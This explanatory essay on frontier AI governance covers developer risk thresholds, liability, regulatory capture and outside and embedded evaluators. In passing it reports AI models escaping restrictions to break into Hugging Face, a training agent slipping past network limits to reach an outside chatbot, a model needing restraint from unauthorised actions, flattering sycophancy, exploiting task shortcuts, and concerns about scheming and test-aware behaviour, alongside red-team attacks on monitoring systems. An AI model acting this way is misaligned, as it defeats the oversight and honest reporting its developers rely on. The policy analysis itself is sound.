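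Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop such policies with METR in 2023, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to create a "forcing function", in which a company would hurry to build certain protections because it could not train its next model without them. Karnofsky defends the move away from hard commitments. Anthropic hopes that setting public goals and grading itself on them can create the same pressure. But its best example of that pressure, the filters it built against chemical and biological weapons requests, dates from when the commitment was binding.

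### Thresholds that are hard to reach or hard to read

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its strongest models, had not crossed the higher of its two biology thresholds. The lower threshold covers help with known kinds of weapon, and the higher covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the higher threshold if it could let a well-funded team design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, as the team would otherwise have to do.

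Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because a developer can see a threshold coming when models improve gradually but not when they improve suddenly. Slow tests do not help much either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get firmer evidence on biology and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

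Anthropic had also reworded this threshold in May 2026 to follow the threat more closely. In 2025, its higher threshold covered models that could substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state. The current wording concerns a smaller team than a state programme, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but it requires the model to stand in for a top specialist through the whole process, which makes it harder. It is therefore unclear whether the current wording is looser or stricter overall. Judging Mythos 5.2 under both wordings would show whether the change made any difference.

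The verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold also matters less than the word "threshold" suggests. If a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to brief policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need much stronger security at that point, but it includes this in its recommendations for the industry rather than in its own plan.

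OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement has drawn sharper criticism. A model reaches it either by being the equivalent of a superhuman research scientist or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Critics object that OpenAI names no test for the research scientist. For a generation of improvement, OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example, but no way to measure whether a later step is as large.

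They also object that the warning would come late. At five times the 2024 pace, six months of research produces as much progress as two and a half years at that year's pace, before anyone could say that the condition had been met. A threshold this loose is hard to weaken, because nobody could show that a given model had crossed it.

Anthropic's equivalent is more precise, but the company concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July.

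In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold is not met when AI tools double a pace of progress that would otherwise have halved, leaving the overall pace unchanged, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. That reading is coherent, but the narrower definition also postpones other duties. The same threshold determines which models count as highly capable, and therefore when the promises about rivals take effect and when Anthropic must let outsiders review a heavily redacted risk report.

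### A launch without a threshold, and thresholds without a verdict

Testers can also raise a concern for which the company has no threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update's automated evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked it, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, and it launched the update on April 25. Users soon showed the model praising bad ideas and encouraging harmful ones, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

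In its own account, OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It had given more weight to the numbers that favoured launching than to an impression that counted against it. The company said that in future it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative. This was an ordinary product failure, far less serious than the catastrophes that safety frameworks cover. OpenAI could undo most of it within days, but it could not undo the theft of a model or an attack that a model had already helped to plan.

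In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. It commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, an earlier preview of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no mention of the tiers in the models' system cards.

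OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that its *Preparedness Framework* remained the basis of its approach. It had tested the models under that framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that the framework has no category for loss of control, the danger OpenAI had been warning about all summer. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. If so, it could answer much of the complaint with little difficulty by publishing them. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

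### When developers stopped

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which required computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

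OpenAI has acted on its cyber threshold before it was certain that a model met it. On August 7 it decided that Astra might have Critical capability and imposed extra monitoring, more than three weeks before it announced that the model had met the threshold. Later tests by the UK AI Security Institute supported that rating. Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI had already chosen in December 2025 to plan as though each new model could reach the High level. A milder form of restraint is to give models to selected partners first, which both OpenAI and Anthropic were doing with some models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic saw no need to pause training as OpenAI had, arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that led to OpenAI's pause.

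A second incident tested the new rules. On September 20 an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, 日本時事新聞 reports, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said its teams were expected to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If that rule covered this alert, staff missed the limit by about two hours.

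OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking. A new central control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

During that pause OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, after its researchers raised concerns. The model was more persistent than its predecessor at completing tasks but had to be kept from taking unauthorised actions along the way. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI had put good test results ahead of staff unease with GPT-4o, but this time staff concerns held up a flagship model. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when OpenAI had reputational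 reasons to look careful, but a delay costs money whatever the motive.

These cases are evidence against the view that a developer will always choose to release a model, but they are weaker evidence that its thresholds work. The two training pauses came only after break-outs, and the statement on GPT-6.1 gave neither the model's score nor a figure for the threshold it had missed. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would apply the same threshold to its next model, or to the same model if a rival had just overtaken the company.

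OpenAI has started to write down its reasoning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those aviation and nuclear operators prepare, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. Its November procedures provide for halting training or withholding a release when the evidence is insufficient. Later that month, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed that developers also agree on limits to capability. A written safety case would let a reviewer see which claim failed and whether the company later changed the standard or the evidence. Currently, OpenAI writes the case, sets the standard of proof and decides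 whether the case meets it.

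## What is the case for leaving the threshold with the developer?

People who defend the developer's role argue that anyone else would do the job worse, because outsiders know less about the model, act more slowly, or write rules that protect large companies from small ones. They rarely claim that companies are disinterested. Several of their arguments are about who should run the tests rather than who should set the threshold. Larch's engineers may be the best people to find out whether it scores 71% or 79%, but that doesn't mean they should be the ones to set the limit at 75%.

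### Who knows the model best

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the industry's position. It says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's own safety process, and that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they built them. Outsiders can check the company's tests, design and run their own, or provide expertise the company lacks. The developer decides when to involve them and sets the scope of their work, then judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum adds that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that assessors' results are hard to compare because no technical standards exist.

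The Forum's members are AI developers, so they have an interest in this arrangement. But outsiders do face practical problems, which OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes. A model's score depends on its "harness", the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber exercises when the harness condensed the model's earlier work while keeping the relevant details. The score also depends on how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) the model may use. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

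Suppose a university laboratory has three weeks to test Larch through a plain chat interface and reports a score of 66%, while the developer's engineers get 79% with their full set-up. If the launch depended on the laboratory's score, Larch would wrongly pass, an error the developer's own test would have prevented.

Outside tests can also overstate what a model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Its reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some tasks, and discounting those successes cut the estimate to about six hours. METR corrected the estimate itself, so a careful outsider with time to read the records can deal with this problem.

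Much of the knowledge gap comes from evaluators' limited access, which a developer can expand. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and, where they need it, records of the models' reasoning. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, would see more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours such evaluators because a company's own reports are limited, however long they are. He admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

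Developers do not have all the relevant knowledge either. The Forum accepts that outsiders may be especially helpful in classified or highly specialised fields, where a company may lack data or expertise. A government that knows why past groups failed to make a biological weapon can judge better than Larch's engineers which laboratory steps matter.

One version of the knowledge argument does apply to the threshold, because regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. Amodei calls this the "Hayekian point" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. A score of 79% might be tolerable if the developer will sell Larch only to 300 vetted hospitals, while 60% might be too high if anyone can download the model and strip out its safeguards. An outsider who set one threshold without knowing the developer's release plans could get both cases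 wrong.

But a developer can tell a regulator its plans. The developer is much less likely to know how many people are attempting an attack, how well hospitals would cope with an outbreak, or how much danger the public will accept. The Hayekian argument is therefore a good reason for a regulator to consult the developer, but a weaker reason to defer to it.

### Models change faster than rules

Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei warns that AI could become enormously more powerful in that time. He concludes that legislators should hurry, but the same difference in speed also makes it risky for them to write a fixed threshold into law.

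One example is the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations, which a draft American bill also used in October 2026. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, asked whether that figure still marked the frontier. He predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If the price of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years, and a threshold meant for the largest companies would also cover start-ups.

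Sacks also objects to the delays a regulator would cause. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reports his warning that a regulator would resemble the state offices that license American drivers, with models in long queues for approval while Chinese developers carried on. Suppose developers submit 30 models a year and an agency can review 20. After two years, 20 models would be waiting, and a new one would wait a year for review. Some of the waiting models would have stronger safeguards than those already on sale.

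However, the review causes the queue. If a regulator publishes a threshold of 75% in advance, Larch's engineers can compare their 79% with it the same afternoon. The objection is therefore much stronger against outside approval than against outside thresholds.

Some thresholds also go out of date faster than others. One that depends on a particular test may last only months, but a limit on the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack need not change with each new model. Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures similarly does not depend on the design of any one aircraft. A regulator could set the limit on attack risk and let the developer keep updating the matching capability threshold, as long as someone checked the developer's estimates.

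Kahn replies that China's rules on labelling data and AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. This shows that China is willing to regulate AI, but not whether American companies would lose ground, because labelling costs a developer much less than a delayed launch.

### Fixing a number before the science is ready

Legislators who act early may also choose the wrong thing to measure. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic expected serious dangers in 2023 and 2024 but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. It feared that an early law would create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and miss the most important risks. It therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their own procedures and test results.

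A developer can replace an ineffective test in weeks, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench. Suppose a legislature had instead written Larch's 200 questions and the 75% threshold into law in 2024. If the questions then leaked and every ordinary model scored above 90%, officials would have to block harmless models or ignore the law.

Current proposals have not solved this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for a federal law for specifying how it would override state laws (pre-emption) far more fully than measurement methods, definitions of thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. "Most of what would make the regime function has yet to be built," the Institute writes, and it expects policymakers to do much of that work.

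Developers face the same shortage of good measures, though, and still have to choose a threshold. Ambiguous tests leave more to the judgement of whoever interprets them, so the developer's conflict of interest matters more. A legislature can also avoid locking a bad test into law by letting an agency set a threshold that expires after a year unless the agency renews it.

By June 2026 Amodei had decided that transparency was no longer enough. He wrote that "now the risks are clearly here", pointing to the cyber abilities of the model Claude Mythos Preview, and called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. Those abilities are good evidence of danger, but they do not show that anyone can measure it well. Anthropic's own quick biology tests had left the level of risk unclear. Officials with the power to block models would often have to rely on judgement too.

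That discretion has its own dangers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a federal framework for frontier models as voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but declined to publish it. If officials hold back a model under unpublished criteria, its developer cannot prepare for the decision, and the public cannot tell a safety judgement from a political favour. Critics can examine a threshold that a developer publishes, even if it is lax.

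### Answering for the result

Another argument is that whoever decides on a release should answer for the consequences. According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks puts that duty on the companies. If a regulator passes a model that later causes harm, its developer can blame the regulator. Staff who know the official limit is 75% may also stop working on safety once the model scores 74%.

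Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the two companies to stop demanding an approval process that supersedes product liability. Sacks believes liability and market pressure already discipline them.

Liability can give a developer a financial reason to reduce risk without any official knowing much about the model. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, for which the developer would have to pay. Its expected bill is $10 million. A filter that halves the chance of harm would reduce that bill by $5 million, so the developer would gain by installing it if it costs $4 million. Gabriel Weil, a professor interviewed for The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, favours this approach over having outsiders prescribe safety standards. Constantin reports that from December 9, 2026,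 the EU will extend strict product liability to standalone software, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

Reputation works in a similar way when customers can see the fault. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. But if a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the victims may not be the developer's customers, and investigators may never learn which model the criminal used.

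Liability is also a weaker incentive when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, and the developer is worth $100 billion. The expected loss is $200 million for society but only $10 million for the developer. A $50 million safeguard that halves the chance would reduce society's expected loss by $100 million but the developer's by only $5 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

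Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* proposes that a company that causes a modest harm pay extra, in punitive damages, if the same failure could easily have caused a catastrophe. This would give developers a reason to care about the largest risks, but only if courts could estimate how much worse an accident might have been. The damages would also come too late if the first accident were the catastrophe.

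In a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Mackenzie Arnold warns that courts may not hold the developer liable for harm from an unexpected capability, because they may treat such harm as unforeseeable. Arnold suggests basing the timing of legal duties on whether anyone could remedy the harm afterwards.

The threat of a lawsuit can even discourage testing. If Larch's engineers run the harder version of the test and record 79%, they create evidence that a victim's lawyer could use, which they would avoid by stopping at 71%. Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability can deter developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". The article favours regulation before harm occurs, with a role for government or neutral experts.

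However, liability and an outside threshold can work together. A driver who keeps to the speed limit can still be liable for a crash. An official pass protects a developer in court only if the law makes it a defence, so legislators could answer Sacks's objection by stating that a pass is not a defence.

The White House has so far chosen an arrangement closer to Sacks's view. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that Trump and several technology executives signed in September. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". An auditor under this agreement could find that a company had applied its own threshold faithfully, even if the threshold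 was much too lax.

### Rules that only large companies can afford

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to serve their own interests, for example by supporting rules that keep competitors out. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" in October 2025. He repeated the charge after Amodei published a plan for federal legislation in November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his objection that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

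Fixed costs favour large companies. In August, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to Kahn. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, it would spend about 0.03% of that on them, while a start-up with $40 million in annual revenue would spend half of its revenue.

Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain size. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and meet a second condition, such as having over $500 million in AI revenue. A revenue condition would keep start-ups exempt even if falling computing costs let them train models that large, so much of Sacks's objection depends on whether the final law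 includes one.

Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, although large chains probably find it easier to comply. The comparison is loose because an AI developer, unlike a restaurant, may need specialists in biological weapons to comply.

Exempting small companies reduces safety. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. A government that wanted to cover these models without overburdening their makers could pay for the tests itself.

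The capture argument is a strong reason not to let large developers write everyone's thresholds. Letting each company write its own would avoid that problem, but so would giving the job to a regulator with no stake in the result. The regulator would need enough experts of its own, because if it depended on the largest companies for advice, it could end up adopting their preferences.

Competition also makes it harder for a developer to be strict alone. Without a law or an enforceable agreement, a rival could win its customers with a laxer threshold. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they fear superintelligence, they can simply agree not to build it. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei's answer: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." According to Constantin, Sacks also rejected the companies' request for an antitrust waiver, saying they wanted to "form a cartel".

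## What do outside evaluators do now, and what can they stop?

Developers already let outsiders do some of their testing, mostly by choice. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The other 166 or so were external, roughly two per system card, and the same few outside organisations appear in several developers' cards. The count is only a rough guide to outside scrutiny, because a short quiz and a month of laboratory work each count as one evaluation, and some outside work may never appear in a system card.

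### Producing facts and judging evidence

Outside assessors do two jobs. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, calls them fact generation and evidence analysis. A university laboratory generates a fact when it puts the 200 questions to Larch and reports a score of 79%. A reviewer who reads the developer's safety report and asks whether one attempt per question can support the claim that Larch is harmless is analysing evidence. Shlegeris sorts recent projects as follows.

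| Assessor | Project | Job |
|---|---|---|
| METR, UK AISI | Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Facts |
| Apollo Research, a safety laboratory | Testing whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly work against their developers | Facts |
| CAISI | Evaluating models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek | Facts |
| METR | Reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models | Evidence |
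| Redwood Research | Reviewing how OpenAI's training treats its models' written reasoning | Evidence |
| SaferAI, a nonprofit | Rating companies' risk management | Evidence |
| METR | Assessing the risk from AI agents inside four developers | Both |

Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should do both jobs, because they need different skills. He also thinks outsiders should generate only a small share of the relevant facts when the risks are greatest. Anyone who judges the whole case will therefore rely mainly on what the company reports.

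When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025, it checked whether the evidence was complete, whether the reasoning held up, and whether Anthropic had good reasons for cutting passages from the public version. It found the cuts justified on balance. This kind of review can catch a bad argument but could easily miss a wrong number in the company's own test results.

Readers also have to take some reviews on trust. A company can show a reviewer trade secrets that it would never publish, and the reviewer can then announce a conclusion without disclosing the facts behind it. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism. It lets the public learn something about secret material, but nobody else can check the conclusion.

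Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them well or to refuse them. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind let an evaluator test a model without Google seeing the prompts.

Assessors must also decide how to grade a company that tells them nothing. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers, marked Google down on security because it had disclosed little. Some Google DeepMind staff then said they found the ratings less credible. But if the site had used its best guess instead, a company with unusually poor security would have scored higher by keeping quiet.

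People often call all of this "auditing". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, speaking in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, warns that such words cover very different activities and that box-ticking exercises can give "false confidence". METR wrote of its own early tests that people should not consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and that it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements and lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and nobody had formally expected the results to inform the decision to release the models.

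### How an engagement works

Outside evaluators usually test a model before release at the developer's invitation, so the developer largely chooses the evaluator, the model and the date. CAISI did not need an invitation to test DeepSeek's models, because anyone can download them, but by then it was too late to prevent their release.

The evaluator then agrees to keep the developer's information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer from leaks. It also means the public may never know that a test had begun if the developer calls it off.

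Next the developer provides access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word.
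- White-box access lets evaluators examine the internals fully and train the model further themselves.

Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Suppose Larch refuses to answer 60 of the 200 questions. An evaluator using an ordinary chat window cannot tell whether Larch lacks the knowledge or has learned to withhold it. A version of Larch without the refusal training, or permission to train the refusals away, would help the evaluator find out. The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a model with a sudden jump in abilities may call for white-box access.

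Evaluators are often short of time as well. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although some assessments last more than 20 working days. In a few days an evaluator can run its existing tests but can do little to design new ones or find out why a tool failed.

Developers usually have some control over what evaluators publish about their findings. METR used to submit certain reports to companies for approval. Its published report on OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of the assurances OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of these cuts affected the report's conclusions, and that the report was not meant as a formal means of oversight.

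METR negotiated more freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

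The companies could still limit what the public learned from the report. They could remove any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could also leave the project without any announcement.

If companies can withdraw from such a project without the public knowing, the published results can mislead even if every sentence is true. Suppose ten companies join, and three withdraw after receiving alarming private reports. The public then reads about seven companies with acceptable results and never learns that the other three took part. METR offered this option to get companies to join a pilot with no established template, which is a fair reason for doing it once, but it is a poor arrangement for regular inspections.

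Finally, the developer decides what to do with the findings. Even published criticism may come too late to affect the decision it concerns. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on October 20 and November 5, according to its *Updates*. Anthropic may have seen the comments earlier, but public pressure could build only after publication.

### Evaluators inside the company

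Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst risks. A model could interfere with its successor's training long before its own release. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which an evaluator cannot learn from the model alone. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

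An embedded evaluator can look at these things directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown flaws. In July and August, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, staff from METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate how the models had behaved.

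In the OpenAI investigation, the visitors had planned to stay for two days but needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. In October, METR reported a third project, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system.

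Working on site can also be safer. A remote evaluator needs passwords or access keys that work over the internet, which thieves can steal. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys, though the key only gave access to models already open to the public. On site, evaluators can use the company's laptops and leave sensitive material in the building.

In September 2026 Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access. Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI, and Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

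Anthropic first turned to the consultancy Accenture for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, including testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

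A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. The METR team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

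### What would make an evaluator independent

More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on how to make embedded evaluation credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

- The company does not own or govern the evaluator, does no other significant business with it, and pays nothing that depends on the findings. The evaluator discloses its conflicts of interest and has full editorial control.
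- The company hosts several evaluators with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the board without a filter. The company has limited time to request cuts, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- The company does not retaliate against unflattering findings, for example through lawsuits, and the evaluator's funding is secure enough to survive them.
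- Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees.

The letter appeared on the same day as Anthropic's agreement with Accenture. A fixed fee for Accenture would satisfy the rule against paying for a particular result. But Accenture ordinarily helps companies and governments adopt AI, so whether it meets the first condition depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic.

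The letter recommends turning such conditions into enforceable standards and gives AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, as an example. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its requirements. Evaluators need at least to be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally to have access to its internals. They also need enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work. METR, SecureBio and the evaluator Transluce are early adopters. METR also helped develop the standard (METR, *Careers*), so evaluators have helped set the rules for their own work.

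An evaluator could meet all five of the letter's conditions and still have no say in whether a developer releases a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

### How much the public gets to read

Charnock and colleagues compare ways that developers and evaluators could handle findings. At one extreme, the public isn't even told that an assessment took place. Disclosing only that it took place may be worse, since readers could assume it found no problems. A summary report gives the main findings and recommendations, while a detailed report adds the evidence and reasoning so that other experts can look for mistakes. But a detailed report takes longer to prepare and may expose weaknesses that attackers could use.

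Developers have reasons to prefer the vaguer options. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI evaluator's notes could also end up in court. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company that allows one also takes on reputational risks that a more secretive rival avoids.

One compromise is an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. It might persuade a nervous company to take part, and the company could still fix whatever the evaluators found. But the company would be most tempted to use the clause when the findings were worst. Public notice of the exit would still be better than the silent exit in METR's pilot, because readers could ask why no report had followed.

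Redaction raises a similar problem. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the project's scope and terms. Amodei has proposed a narrower right for Anthropic, which could cut material that is sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons, or confidential to a third party, but could not cut a finding just because it is unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover a lot. If Larch's developer had skipped a safety check to save computing costs, it could argue that the costs were a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator state whether any cut was material to the conclusions, which would warn readers without revealing the secret.

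They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, because a company's systems change too fast for an occasional visit to give lasting assurance. A developer that chooses the dates of visits may also invite evaluators when it expects a good result. However, evaluators who are there permanently may grow too friendly with the people they assess, so colleagues who work elsewhere could review their findings.

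The same proposal would make a named senior employee responsible for answering the findings, and send serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. The developer would publish its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. METR's public report on its first project at Anthropic doesn't describe any such procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a flaw.

### Who pays the evaluators

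*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the organisations that help evaluate them. It also found that funding for outside evaluation comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would explain. The paper maps only the funding that organisations disclose.

METR relies mainly on donations. It lists foundations, individuals and UK AISI among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, previously wrote that it was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and these donations made up less than half of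 its funding.

METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which can be valuable. The AI-assisted analysis for the Hugging Face investigation, for example, cost about $400,000 in usage credits. METR needs access even more than credits, because it cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation.

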